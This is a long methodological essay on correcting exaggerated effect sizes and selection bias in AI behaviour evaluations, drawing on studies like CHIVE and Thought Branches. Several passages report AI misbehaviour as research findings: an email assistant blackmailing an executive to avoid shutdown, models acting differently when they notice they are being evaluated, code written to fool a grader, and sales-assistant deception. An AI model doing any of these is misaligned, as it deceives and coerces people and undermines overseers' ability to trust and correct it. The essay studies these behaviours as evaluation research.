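*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) automated the study of individual cases with a pipeline called CHIVE. It runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. A second model reads the 30 responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. An investigator agent then tries about 10 to 15 edits of the prompt, with 30 new responses for each, and a judge scores how well the experiments support the resulting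 explanation.

In one prompt, the investigator asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the model made this error in 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues use these experiments to construct claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 points. They label a claim true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and they leave out claims in between. Noise alone would produce a 50-point difference at most about once in 7,000 comparisons, so nearly all the claims labelled true must describe real changes. But some of the measured changes will be exaggerated. An edit that truly lowers a rate by 40 points, from 70% to 30%, has about a one-in-four chance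 of producing a measured change of 50 points or more, and when it does, the measured change averages 55 points.

An edit can have an effect even if it is labelled false. An edit that lowers a rate from 60% to 40% would be labelled false about a third of the time. That label is correct for the question about 30 points, but an evaluator of sales assistants would care about a 20-point change.

#### Does CHIVE measure the base rate again after screening?

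The pipeline apparently doesn't rerun the original prompt to measure a behaviour's base rate, since the paper describes no new run. A grader counts the behaviour once, in the same 30 responses that led the pipeline to select it, which biases the base rate upwards. For instance, a behaviour with a true rate of 20% has about a 13% chance of appearing in at least 9 of 30 responses, and when it does, its measured rate averages 33%. An edit that changed nothing would then seem to reduce the rate by 13 points on average.

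This bias can't create many true labels, because a fall of 50 points requires a measured base rate of at least 50%. But every edit in an investigation is compared with the same 30 original responses, so a base rate that comes out too high by chance inflates all the measured reductions. Sampling another 30 responses to the original prompt would remove the problem and take little compute.

Karvonen and colleagues check the edits by having an agent redo each one from a description of what it is meant to change. They keep only the claims that reproduce, about 90% of them. This check is demanding in one respect, since the new edit may use different words. They do not describe measuring the base rate again.

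#### Filtered and unfiltered results

For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues then removed claims with a vague mechanism and balanced the rest between true and false, which left 1,637. Removing claims that failed to reproduce or whose edit changed several things at once reduced the set to 1,294.

They used the claims to test interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activations. A predictor model received a model transcript and had to judge whether a claim about it was true. None of three tools improved the predictor's judgments on either the filtered claims or all 4,433 claims, so the filters don't explain the result. But models trained to predict their own behaviour roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 on the filtered claims and did slightly better than it on the unfiltered ones.

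The "unfiltered" claims are still only those left after screening for unexpected behaviour, filtering by the judge's score and excluding medium-sized effects. Between 47% and 53% of them are true, but this isn't an estimate of how often prompt edits matter. The share is near half because, for each investigation, a model picked up to two experiments that revealed a cause and up to two that ruled one out.

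In a blog post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues say that most of the behaviours in it are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, while developers use interpretability tools on harder cases, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. They consider the tools' failure a discouraging sign for those harder cases, but not a direct test of them.

### From planted hints to general questions

Karvonen and colleagues also cite a training method whose gain shrank in a broader setting, from 35 points when researchers planted a hint in the prompt to 2 points on more general benchmark questions. The original paper reports both figures, but they are less directly comparable than this summary suggests.

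Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that would let a second model predict their answers to altered prompts. In the hint setting, the prompt included a cue such as a professor's opinion, and the second model judged whether the cue had determined the first model's answer. In the general setting, the second model had to predict the answer to a related question, perhaps one asking for the least of something instead of the most. The 35- and 2-point gains therefore come from training, not from editing a prompt.

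Hase and Potts trained the models separately for the two settings. They measured performance by accuracy on general questions and, on hints, by the geometric mean of two rates: the share of influenced answers that the second model caught and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly cleared. The geometric mean can rise much faster than accuracy. Suppose a cue influences 35% of answers and the second model never flags an uninfluenced answer. If it catches 81% of the influenced answers after training instead of 25%, the geometric mean rises by 40 points and accuracy by only 20.

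So the original paper supports the broad conclusion that success with hints may not carry over, but not the claim that the same effect was 17 times smaller elsewhere. A second comparison in the paper is cleaner because it uses the same scale, model and source of questions. For Qwen3-235B on exam questions, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that recommended an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one. A study that used only the first kind of cue would have given a far too optimistic picture of cues in general.

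### When a model mentions that it is under evaluation

Evaluators sometimes find a transcript in which a model writes that the situation looks like a test and then behaves well. They may conclude that it behaved well because it noticed the test. A 2026 study examined this across eight open-weight reasoning models and four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion.

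The study inserted sentences about being evaluated into reasoning that lacked them, and compared the results with those from inserting neutral sentences in the same place. In other cases, it removed such remarks from the reasoning and had the model continue without them. It also ran each prompt ten times and compared the runs that mentioned evaluation with those that didn't.

The overall effects were small. Sentences inserted a third of the way through the reasoning had almost no effect on any benchmark, removing the remarks caused small shifts, and the natural comparison showed differences of at most 3.7 percentage points. Sentences at the start of the reasoning caused the largest pooled shift, moving political answers 11.3 points towards a noncommittal stance.

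Some individual models moved much more. GPT-OSS-120b shifted towards left-leaning answers on the political benchmark by 26.1 points, while the other models that moved became less committal. With 500 prompts, chance error would be about 3 points at most, so the shift is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the other seven models hadn't moved, the average of the eight would have shifted by only 3.3 points. On the safety benchmark, most of the effect came from a single model, Qwen3-32B.

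A researcher who studied only GPT-OSS-120b on political questions would have overestimated the effect for the other models, but would have missed it by reading only the pooled average. The models seldom behaved unsafely to begin with, so a floor effect also limits the safety result.

### Does an inserted sentence work like the model's own?

The small effects could be partly due to the use of inserted sentences. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences inserted from outside with sentences the model produced itself. In the main scenario, an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and will shut it down that afternoon. The assistant sometimes responds with blackmail.

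Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by adding doubt, ethical concerns or other second thoughts to a model's reasoning. They took some sentences from outside the current run, either writing them by hand or copying them from other models or from the same model's other runs. For comparison, they had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those that expressed the intended thought. The effects of the outside sentences clustered near zero, as these often fitted badly and the model ignored or quickly overrode them. The sentences generated within the run had much larger effects, and for some intended thoughts they eliminated blackmail altogether.

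This is a reason to doubt null results from inserted sentences, including those in the evaluation-awareness study. It can't fully explain that study's result, because removing the remarks and resampling also caused only small shifts. It also doesn't apply in the same way to an edited prompt, which the model didn't write.

*Thought Branches* itself has few scenarios. For the blackmail analysis, Macar and colleagues used 20 lines of reasoning from each of four models, all from the same scenario and all ending in blackmail, and ran 100 continuations from each sentence. So $m$ is 1 in the variance formula, and running more continuations can't show how the effects vary between scenarios. A whistleblowing scenario gave similar results for the inserted sentences, which is slight evidence that those results hold beyond one scenario.

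Macar and colleagues also chose their other cases for large effects or variable behaviour. In a study of hints, they kept 40 exam questions on which a hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 points, and in a hiring study they kept eight prompts with variable decisions. Choosing cases this way makes sense for studying how an influence works, because a hint with no effect leaves nothing to explain, but it can't show how often hints work. They acknowledge that their experiments concentrate on specific prompts, and call the work a proof of concept.

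### What a single case can establish

A large average effect doesn't show what caused it, and a small one can hide serious cases. Suppose an edit raises the rate of a dangerous behaviour from 0% to 50% in one scenario out of 1,000 and does nothing in the others. The average rises by only 0.05 percentage points. An evaluator who ran every scenario once with the edit would have a 50% chance of seeing the behaviour in that scenario, but if she ran that scenario 30 times, she would expect to see it 15 times. The single case is much better evidence than the average for a developer who has to decide whether a model can ever be led to do something.

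Investigators can also edit a single case repeatedly to isolate a cause. In the `randomNum` case, the model made the error in 93% of responses when the investigator showed it the function without the surrounding code, so that code did not cause the error. Renaming the parameters to `upper` and `lower` reduced the error rate only to 57%, whereas renaming them to `range` and `offset` reduced it to 20%. Together, these results are good evidence that names suggesting limits mislead the model. An average over thousands of coding questions would show only that the model sometimes makes mistakes.

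These experiments can correct explanations that seem obvious from reading. In one CHIVE case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list and always included *Phineas and Ferb*, explaining in its reasoning that the show was popular. When Karvonen and colleagues moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Similarly, the reasoning that led to blackmail often included statements about survival, which a reader could take for the motive. Macar and colleagues found that removing these statements had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that formed a plan had more. They add that this doesn't settle whether the models have a drive for self-preservation, since such a drive might not appear in the text.

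### What has to be added before a finding describes a suite

The evaluator first needs a version of the finding that applies to more than one item. The sentence about a sales target can go into any sales scenario, but renaming `max` and `min` makes no sense for most prompts. She could test the more general hypothesis that misleading parameter names cause errors, but she would have to state in advance which items it covers and how to edit them. The change in the suite average depends as much on the share of items covered as on the size of the effect. If the hypothesis applies to 5% of a suite and the average effect on those items is 40 points, the suite average changes by 2 points.

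She then needs a random sample of the items in question, drawn without regard to whether they showed the behaviour. If some kinds of item are rare, she can sample them more heavily, as long as she weights each kind's results by its share of the suite. She should leave the case that suggested the hypothesis out of the estimate, or count it as only one item.

Each sampled item needs new runs with and without the edit, and preferably also runs with a paraphrase of similar size as a baseline, as in the study by Yang and colleagues. Edits to the reasoning also require several openings per item, because one opening may be unusual even for its own prompt.

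Testing the sales assistant on 50 random scenarios, with 20 runs per condition, would take 2,000 runs for the basic comparison. If $\tau$ is 15 points, the standard error of the average effect is about 3 points, so an average rise of 8 points would have a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 14. That would support a claim about the average, even if the original 50-point case was exceptional. To claim that the effect is *common*, she would also have to estimate the share of scenarios affected, which takes more than counting the significant ones.

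She should report the estimates for all 50 scenarios and how much the effect varies between them. If the sentence raises deception by 8 points on average and the true effects vary by 15, it probably lowers deception in some scenarios. If they vary by only 3, it raises deception in nearly every scenario, and the 50-point effect in the original case needs a separate explanation.

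## How can exaggerated effect sizes be corrected?

Suppose one of the researcher's flagged agent tasks has an estimated effect of 30 percentage points, with a standard error of 12.5. The estimate is 2.4 standard errors above zero, so it is significant but probably too high. She can shrink it towards the results of the other items, work out which true effects tend to produce such an estimate among significant results, or rerun the task and use only the new estimate.

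### Shrinkage towards the other items

Shrinkage pulls every estimate towards a common value, and pulls noisy estimates further than precise ones. The researcher needs an estimate and a standard error for every item in the suite, flagged or not. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$ (the between-item variation), and an item has estimate $y$ and standard error $s$, the corrected estimate is

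$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,y+\frac{s^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,m$$

Suppose an item has an estimated effect of 30 points with a standard error of 12.5. If true effects across items have a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 5, the item's own estimate gets a weight of $25/(25+156.25)$, or 14%, and the common mean gets the other 86%. The corrected estimate is about 13 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 22. With a standard error of 5, the corrected estimate would have been 20 points.

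The large cut from 30 points to 13 is justified because a true effect of 30 would be four standard deviations above the mean. Items with effects that large are far rarer than items with an ordinary effect and a lucky set of runs.

Shrinkage also removes the false difference between precise and noisy items. The table uses the earlier suite of 100 chats and 100 agent tasks, except that the true effects now vary by 5 points around their mean of 10.

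| Items flagged with a positive effect | Chats (standard error 5) | Agent tasks (standard error 12.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 15.5 points | 31.4 points |
| Average after shrinkage | 12.8 points | 12.9 points |
| Average true effect | 12.8 points | 12.9 points |

Van Zwet and Cator argue that shrinkage is necessary to *reduce* bias in results that someone picked out as interesting, although statisticians usually defend it as accepting some bias to get less noise. If we fix one true effect and repeat the experiment many times, the raw estimates average out to the truth and the shrunken ones do not. But a reader of a flagged list knows the estimate and not the true effect. Among agent tasks with an estimate of 30, the true effects average 13, so the raw estimate is 17 points too high on average and the shrunken one is right on average. The shrunken estimate is also right on average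 at every other value of the raw estimate, and therefore for any group of items that the researcher selects by their estimates. Van Zwet and Cator prove, for a common mean of zero, that the bias in the size of the shrunken estimates vanishes as the selection threshold rises, while the bias in the raw ones does not.

Shrinkage makes estimates less accurate for items with exceptional effects. If an agent task's true effect is 30 points, its shrunken estimate will average only 13 points over repeated experiments. In this suite, shrinkage gives a smaller expected squared error than the raw estimate for any agent task whose true effect is within about 14 points of the mean. This covers nearly all of the agent tasks if their effects are normally distributed. Real effects often aren't normally distributed, but *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) reports simulations built from real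 experiments with non-normal effects, in which shrinkage improved the estimates for at least 85% of the treatments. It helped even in experiments with relatively few treatments.

### Where the mean and the variation come from

The researcher can estimate $m$ by averaging all the items' estimates. To estimate $\tau$, she subtracts the variance due to chance error from the variance of the estimates, then takes the square root. The variance across agent tasks should be about 181, and 156 of that (12.5 squared) is due to chance. That leaves 25, so $\tau$ is 5.

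That subtraction is unreliable when the items are noisy. With 100 agent tasks, the remainder could easily be anywhere from 0 to about 75, giving a corrected estimate for her task between 10 and 16 points. The chats are a better source of $\tau$, since the same calculation there would usually give a remainder between 11 and 39 and a corrected estimate between 11 and 14 points. But using $\tau$ from the chats means assuming that the sentence's effect varies as much among agent tasks as among chats.

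When a behaviour is rare, an item may produce no misleading answers in 30 runs under either condition. Its calculated standard error is then zero, and the formula would give its estimate full weight. A hierarchical model of the counts avoids this because it jointly estimates the rates on all items and the variation between them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses such models for language-model evaluations with repeated runs. Each item's estimate draws on data from the other items but still reflects that item's own characteristics. These models estimate performance, not the effect of an edit, but the researcher could add an edit effect that varies by item.

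Pooling is also possible with very few items, although the data then provide little information about $\tau$. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people who had access to a language model with people who had only the internet, on five tasks. The study fitted both separate and pooled models of the tasks and used cross-validation to choose a pooled one. That comparison is worth copying because it tests whether the items are similar enough for data on one to improve the estimates for the others.

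The true effects need not follow a normal distribution. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, compare corrections for genetic studies, which test up to a million or more DNA variants and report the significant ones. One of them rests on Tweedie's formula. If $z$ is an item's estimate divided by its standard error, $\mu$ is its true effect in the same units, and $p(z)$ is the density of $z$ across all items, then

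$$E(\mu\mid z)=z+\frac{d}{dz}\log p(z)$$

Where the density is falling, chance has raised more items to $z$ than it has lowered to $z$, so the correction is downward. The researcher has to estimate only the density of the observed results, not the distribution of the true effects. With the normal distribution assumed above, the formula gives the same 13 points.

This version can fail when items differ in noise. If she pooled chats and agent tasks into one density, a value of 2.4 would look ordinary, because the chats have larger effects relative to their standard errors. The corrected estimate for her agent task would then be about 23 points instead of 13, so she needs a separate density for each level of noise. Extreme results are also hard to correct, because there are too few of them to estimate the slope of the density well. Forde and colleagues note that other corrections can therefore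 do better for large effects.

### When only the flagged items are available

A reader who has only the 13 or so flagged agent tasks can't estimate the mean or the variation as described above. The flagged estimates average about 31 points, and they vary *less* than a full set of estimates would from chance error alone, because the threshold has cut off most of the distribution. The subtraction would give $\tau=0$, and shrinkage would pull every task to 31 points, raising the estimate of 30.

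The reader would have to take $m$ and $\tau$ from somewhere else. For online experiments at Meta, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, estimate $\tau$ from a curated set of past experiments and usually set $m$ to zero. An evaluator could use earlier prompt edits on similar scenarios. The choice of $\tau$ matters a great deal for a noisy item. With $m$ at zero, the 30 points become 4 if $\tau$ is 5 and 22 if $\tau$ is 20. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian estimates are arguably especially sensitive to such choices for selected results.

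### Effects that fall into distinct groups

Suppose the sentence does nothing on 90% of the items and raises deception by 30 points on the other 10%. The mean effect is then 3 points, with a standard deviation of 9. The normal formula shrinks the agent task's estimate from 30 points to 12, an effect that no item in the suite has. A calculation that accounts for the two groups gives a probability of about two-thirds that the true effect is 30 points and one-third that it is zero. For a chat with the same estimate and a standard error of 5 points, the normal formula gives 24 points, although the true effect is almost certainly 30.

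If the researcher knows the groups in advance, she can estimate a separate mean for each. If she doesn't, she can use a distribution that allows for a few large effects. Mudd and colleagues get a similar result with a shortcut, in which each experiment has its own version of $\tau^2$, calculated as

$$\frac{(y-m)^2+\tau^2}{4}$$

An estimate far from the mean therefore shrinks less. With $m=10$ and $\tau=5$, an agent task's estimate of 60 points would become 50, whereas the ordinary formula gives 17. Mudd and colleagues report that their method had less bias and better interval coverage than existing methods, both in simulations and on Meta's own experiments. However, it corrects less for ordinary luck. Her task's estimate of 30 points becomes 18, but if the normal assumption was right, the true effects behind such estimates average 13.

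Shrinkage can also fail when researchers test one change repeatedly and keep only the experiments that pass. If the researcher ran the same agent task five times and reported only the set of runs that reached significance, she would have to model that selection as well. Mudd and colleagues explain that shrinkage needs no further adjustment when an organisation instead tests many different changes and keeps those that pass, because each change has its own true effect and its own luck.

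### Estimating from the flagged result alone

Conditional estimation needs only the item's estimate, its standard error and the threshold it had to pass. The idea is to ask how likely an estimate of 30 points would be *among significant results*, for each possible true effect. With $c=1.96$, the likelihood that Forde and colleagues give is

$$L(\mu)=\frac{\varphi(z-\mu)}{\Phi(\mu-c)+\Phi(-\mu-c)}$$

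The numerator is the ordinary likelihood of the result, and the denominator is the power. For the agent task, with $z=2.4$:

| Supposed true effect | Ordinary likelihood | Power | Likelihood given significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.022 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 5 points | 0.054 | 7% | 0.79 |
| 11 points | 0.127 | 14% | 0.88 |
| 20 points | 0.290 | 36% | 0.81 |
| 30 points | 0.399 | 67% | 0.60 |

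The ordinary likelihood is highest at 30 points. Dividing it by power moves the maximum to about 11 points, which is the conditional estimate. If that were the true effect, the significant estimates, positive and negative together, would average exactly 30 points.

This agrees well with the 13 points from shrinkage, but partly by luck. The last column hardly changes between 5 and 20 points, so the data fit any effect in that range about equally well. The ordinary 95% interval is 5.5 to 54.5 points. Allowing for selection changes it to about −6 to 52, which includes zero, so the significant result no longer rules out that the sentence has no effect.

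The estimate itself is just as unstable. One more misleading answer in the 32 runs with the added sentence would raise the raw estimate by 3 points and the conditional estimate from 11 to about 20. If the researcher would have reported only increases in deception, she should condition on a significant *positive* result, which lowers the estimate to 6 points. Geneticists sometimes replace the peak of the likelihood curve with its average, which is about 20 points here, or with the midpoint between the two, about 15. All of these are reasonable estimates from the same flat curve. The problem disappears when the raw estimate is far above the threshold. An estimate of 50 points, for example, would be corrected to 49.

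Forde and colleagues tested the conditional methods on simulated data and on genetic data for body mass index, type 2 diabetes and height. They judged each method mainly by its squared error on the significant variants. Conditional methods tended to perform poorly, as one would expect, since they correct each result as if no others existed. The alternatives, which use information from all the variants, performed similarly to one another. An evaluator with the whole suite's results has little reason to discard the unflagged ones, so conditional estimation is mainly useful to a reader who has only the flagged results.

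### Conditional estimates after a multiple-testing correction

With a procedure such as Benjamini–Hochberg, the threshold for one item depends on the results for the others, so the simple calculation no longer applies. Dzemski, Okui and Wang (2025), in *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing*, work out which values an item's test statistic could have taken without changing the list of significant results. They then find the true effect for which the observed statistic would be the median of the distribution restricted to those values. Given the list of significant results, this estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. In the example, the method gives about 14 points for a single item with an ordinary test. Their algorithm can handle hundreds of tests.

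In 2005, Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed instead widening each interval while keeping it centred on the raw estimate. If 65 of 200 items are significant, each 95% interval becomes a 98.4% interval, which for the agent task runs from about 0 to 60 points. This limits the average share of reported intervals that miss the true effect. But as Dzemski and colleagues point out, it deals with uncertainty, not bias, and offers no corrected estimate. Their own intervals are asymmetric, so they can extend further down than up when a result is barely significant.

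They reanalysed an experiment on whether an offer to match donations makes people more likely to give. Two of four political subgroups showed a significant effect. In Republican-voting counties of Republican-voting states, correction barely changed the estimate of 0.072 standard deviations. In Democratic-voting counties of those states, the estimate of 0.053 was only just significant. Correction changed it to between −0.007 and −0.109, depending on the multiple-testing procedure. They also reanalysed the returns of 371 mutual funds. Five funds significantly beat the market, and correction lowered their estimated monthly excess returns only slightly.

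Corrections can increase an estimate if the results are correlated. The same donation experiment measured several outcomes for the same people. When Dzemski and colleagues conditioned on the full pattern of significant and non-significant outcomes, the estimated effect on total money raised (including the match) rose from 0.255 to 0.534 standard deviations under one procedure. A closely related outcome had just missed significance, which suggested that chance had lowered both estimates. When they conditioned only on which outcomes were significant, the estimate was 0.254. An evaluator would face this problem if she scored several behaviours in the same runs, and she should decide beforehand whether her interpretation depends on what was *not* significant. The method also requires the results of every test, so it can't correct a report that omits some of them.

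### Fresh runs on the same item

The simplest correction is to rerun the agent task and estimate the effect only from the new runs. This requires no assumptions about the other items and no record of the threshold. But another 32 runs per condition would still give a standard error of 12.5 points, so the researcher would need about 200 per condition to reduce it to 5.

Averaging the old and new estimates would bring back half of the exaggeration. She has to report every task she retests, because filtering the new results for significance would exaggerate them again. If she reruns all 13 flagged agent tasks with 32 runs per condition and reports only those that are significant again, their new estimates will average about 31 points, as before.

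She could also hold back half of the original 32 runs instead of running new ones. But the standard error in each half would be about 18 points, and the power to flag a 10-point effect would fall from 13% to 9%. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* describes a resampling method that geneticists use when they can't collect new data. They draw a random sample from the existing data with replacement, test for significance in that sample, and estimate the effect again in the data left out of it. Repeating this shows how much significant estimates tend to exceed those from the left-out data.

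According to Forde and colleagues, an early version of this method still gave estimates that were too high when the true effect was small. This happens because resampling starts from the observed effect, which is 30 points in the example. If the true effect were 30 points, significant estimates would be only about 7 points too high on average. A simple simulation of this kind would therefore reduce the estimate from 30 points to 23, which is far above the 13 from shrinkage.

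### Fresh items, and the JANUS procedure

Testing a pattern across items requires new items. If the researcher notices that most of her flagged tasks involve elderly customers, she needs new scenarios with both elderly and younger customers.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, built a procedure called JANUS around this kind of holdout (data set aside before selection). JANUS looks for properties of test items that are associated with more or fewer errors. An auditor first lists yes-or-no properties, such as whether an item has a long input. JANUS then divides the items into a discovery set and a holdout set. In the discovery set, it calculates the model's error rate on items with each property minus the error rate on items without it.

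To find out how large a difference chance can produce, JANUS creates decoys. A decoy is a copy of a real property with the yes and no labels shuffled among the items, so that it has the same group sizes but no real connection with errors. Let $R(t)$ be the number of real properties whose difference is at least $t$, in either direction, and $D(t)$ the number of decoys. With $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys, the estimated share of false findings at threshold $t$ is

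$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(t)}{\max(1,R(t))}$$

JANUS sets the threshold at the smallest observed difference for which this share is 10% or less. It then tests the properties that pass on the holdout set. JANUS confirms a property if enough holdout items have it and enough lack it, and if the difference is at least 10 points in the same direction as before.

For a controlled audit, Repantis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a project's renewal code in linked tables. They made some questions harder by requiring three table lookups instead of one. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. With 80 questions in each set, ten properties and 200 decoys, JANUS confirmed six patterns.

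| Property | Difference in error rate, discovery | Difference in error rate, holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Long lookup chain | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain, indirect question | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusing extra rows | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusing extra rows | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables written as running text | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | −25 | −30 |

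The three largest differences shrank in the holdout set and the three smallest grew, which is the pattern selection and chance usually produce when the real effects are large. All six properties that passed discovery also passed the holdout check, so the holdout figures here were not filtered a second time. Five of the six describe the same difficulty with long chains, so the audit recovered one planted problem and a weaker association with row position.

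Repantis and colleagues then audited samples from two public benchmarks. They used 150 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 115 from LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents. None of the 7 properties on MuSiQue or the 41 on LongBench v2 passed the discovery stage. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2 with a different split and a looser rule, one property passed. Questions with that property had an error rate 36 points lower than the other questions in the discovery set, but only 5 points lower in the holdout set.

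#### False reports and missed patterns

The decoys added little. Ordinary permutation tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure set at 10% selected the same six patterns in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks. To compare how often the two methods report false patterns, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that any pattern had to be false. They applied the same holdout check after both methods. JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 3.3% of shuffles for the controlled audit, 2.6% for MuSiQue and 8.5% for LongBench v2. Benjamini–Hochberg did so in 1.4%, 1.6% and 1.4%, respectively.

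The number of decoys explains part of the gap. With only 100 decoys for 41 properties, all of them can fall short of a difference that chance could well produce, and the estimated share of false findings is then zero. Raising the number to 1,000, in a run with a different random seed, reduced the share of shuffles with confirmed false patterns on LongBench v2 from 8.4% to 3.7%. Unless a reason to use decoys emerges, an evaluator with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties would do better with permutation tests, Benjamini–Hochberg and the holdout check.

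The empty benchmark results are weak evidence that no patterns exist. In simulations with one real pattern and a 40% error rate elsewhere, JANUS confirmed a 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. To reach 80% power, it needed a difference of about 36 to 37 points with the sample sizes of the controlled audit and MuSiQue, and 46 to 47 points with those of LongBench v2. Repantis and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark audits can't rule out moderate differences.

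Reporting only the properties that meet the 10-point minimum in the holdout set also exaggerates effect sizes. Suppose a property truly raises the error rate by 5 points, and an audit has 40 holdout questions on each side. The holdout differences that reach 10 points in the right direction average about 17 points. An evaluator can avoid this exaggeration by publishing the holdout differences for all the properties that reached the second stage, including those that failed there.

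### When splitting the data does not help

A holdout works because chance errors in the new data are independent of those in the old, so it can't correct an error that both sets share. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how much a shared error can distort the evaluation of policies, meaning rules for deciding who gets which treatment.

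One of their cases is the assignment of refugees to cities. Researchers train a model on past placements to predict whether a person would find work in each city, then choose the assignment with the best predicted outcomes. Nobody observes how a refugee would have done in a different city, so many studies use predictions again to estimate the benefit. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions from *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their policies this way. A common safeguard is to split the data and train one model for choosing the policy and another for evaluating it.

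A simplified version of one of their proofs shows why this fails. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to zero at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin fits these data well, with a typical error of about 6. But it predicts the highest benefit, 99.5, at the maximum dose, where the true benefit is zero. If the researchers split a very large dataset in two and fit a line to each half, they get the same line twice, so the second half appears to confirm the mistaken prediction from the first. A more flexible model can have the same problem, because the techniques that stop it from fitting noise also bias its predictions where data are sparse. The search for the best policy then tends to pick the cases where the prediction is too high.

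To test this under realistic conditions, Bastani and colleagues simulated refugees and 43 locations so that no assignment could raise the employment rate. Prediction-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% in published studies of real refugees. Bastani and colleagues stress that this does not show that the published policies are ineffective. After they shared their criticism privately, one of the research teams re-estimated its gains without relying on predicted outcomes.

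Rerunning an agent task is different because the researcher observes the outcome of interest. She can run the same task with and without the sentence as often as she likes, and the share of misleading runs in each condition is an unbiased estimate of the rate for that condition. Bastani and colleagues make this exception for experiments that apply one of a few treatments to everyone, such as an A/B test.

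The exception holds only if she measures the behaviour directly. If she used a model trained on the tested scenarios to predict the sentence's effect on untested ones, and then picked the scenarios with the largest predicted effects, she would have the same problem as in the refugee case. A biased grader causes a similar problem. If the added sentence makes the assistant sound pushier, and the grader scores pushiness as deception, fresh runs will keep reproducing the false effect. To discover the error, she would need a different grader or people to read a sample of the transcripts.

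### Which method suits which data

| Data at hand | Suitable correction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates and standard errors for all items | Shrinkage | Underestimates truly exceptional items |
| Flagged items only, with results of similar past edits | Shrinkage with a mean and variation from the past results | The past edits may not be comparable |
| Flagged items only, with standard errors and the threshold | Conditional estimation | Very unstable near the threshold |
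| Access to the model | Fresh runs on the flagged items | Cost, and filtering the new results again |
| A supply of new items | Holdout test of the pattern | Low power for moderate differences |

Shrinkage needs only the runs the researcher already has, so she can apply it to every item in her suite. Retesting 13 agent tasks with 200 fresh runs per condition would take 5,200 runs, nearly as many as the 6,400 she used to test all 100 tasks. It makes sense to save fresh runs for the few tasks where a decision depends on the size of the effect, or where she suspects that an item really is exceptional and shrinkage has hidden it. Comparing the chats with the agent tasks as groups needs a further adjustment, because correcting each estimate does not change which items got onto the list of significant results.

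## How can comparisons between kinds of item be corrected?

Shrinkage and fresh runs correct the sizes of the flagged effects, but the researcher's list still contains 52 chats and only 13 agent tasks. If she tests whether those counts differ, the p-value is below one in a million, although the added sentence raises deception by the same 10 points on every item. To compare the two kinds fairly, she has to account for how easily the test could flag each item, or ignore the flags and compare all the estimates.

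In most suites, the categories of interest overlap only partly with the differences in noise. Suppose her 200 scenarios also divide into sales of financial products and health products, and most of the financial ones are chats.

| | Financial products | Health products |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 41 of 80 flagged | 10 of 20 flagged |
| Agent tasks | 3 of 20 flagged | 10 of 80 flagged |
| Total | 44 of 100 flagged | 20 of 100 flagged |

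An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.0005 for the difference between 44 and 20. But the product makes no difference among the chats, where the test flags about half of the items of either kind, and only a negligible difference among the agent tasks.

### GOseq

Biologists have the same problem when they ask whether a functional category is overrepresented among flagged genes. GOseq, the method of Young and colleagues, has three steps:

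1. Mark every gene as flagged or not, using any significance test.
2. Fit a smooth curve that gives the probability of being flagged at each gene length. The curve can only rise, because power rises with the number of fragments.
3. Draw many random sets of genes, each as large as the flagged set, giving every gene a chance of selection proportional to its value on the curve. The p-value for a category is the share of random sets that contain at least as many of its genes as the flagged set does.

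The standard test differs only in the third step, where it gives every gene the same chance of being drawn. In the sales example, the researcher would expect 32 financial scenarios among the 64 flagged items if every item had the same chance. If she weights the draws by the flagging rates for chats and agent tasks, she should expect about 42, so the 44 she found are not surprising.

Young and colleagues tried GOseq on prostate cancer cells treated with androgen. Eight of the top 25 categories changed, as did about 20% in longer lists. Translational elongation, a category of very short genes, rose from 92nd place to 8th, while zinc ion binding, whose genes are long, fell from 13th to 145th.

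Young and colleagues then replaced length with the total number of fragments per gene, which also depends on how active the gene is. More than half of the significant categories differed from the standard results, and only one category was in the top ten of both analyses. The category "membrane" ranked 16th in the standard analysis, 702nd after correcting for length and first after correcting for fragment count. They say it is always necessary to correct for length, but that whether to correct for activity too depends on the biological question.

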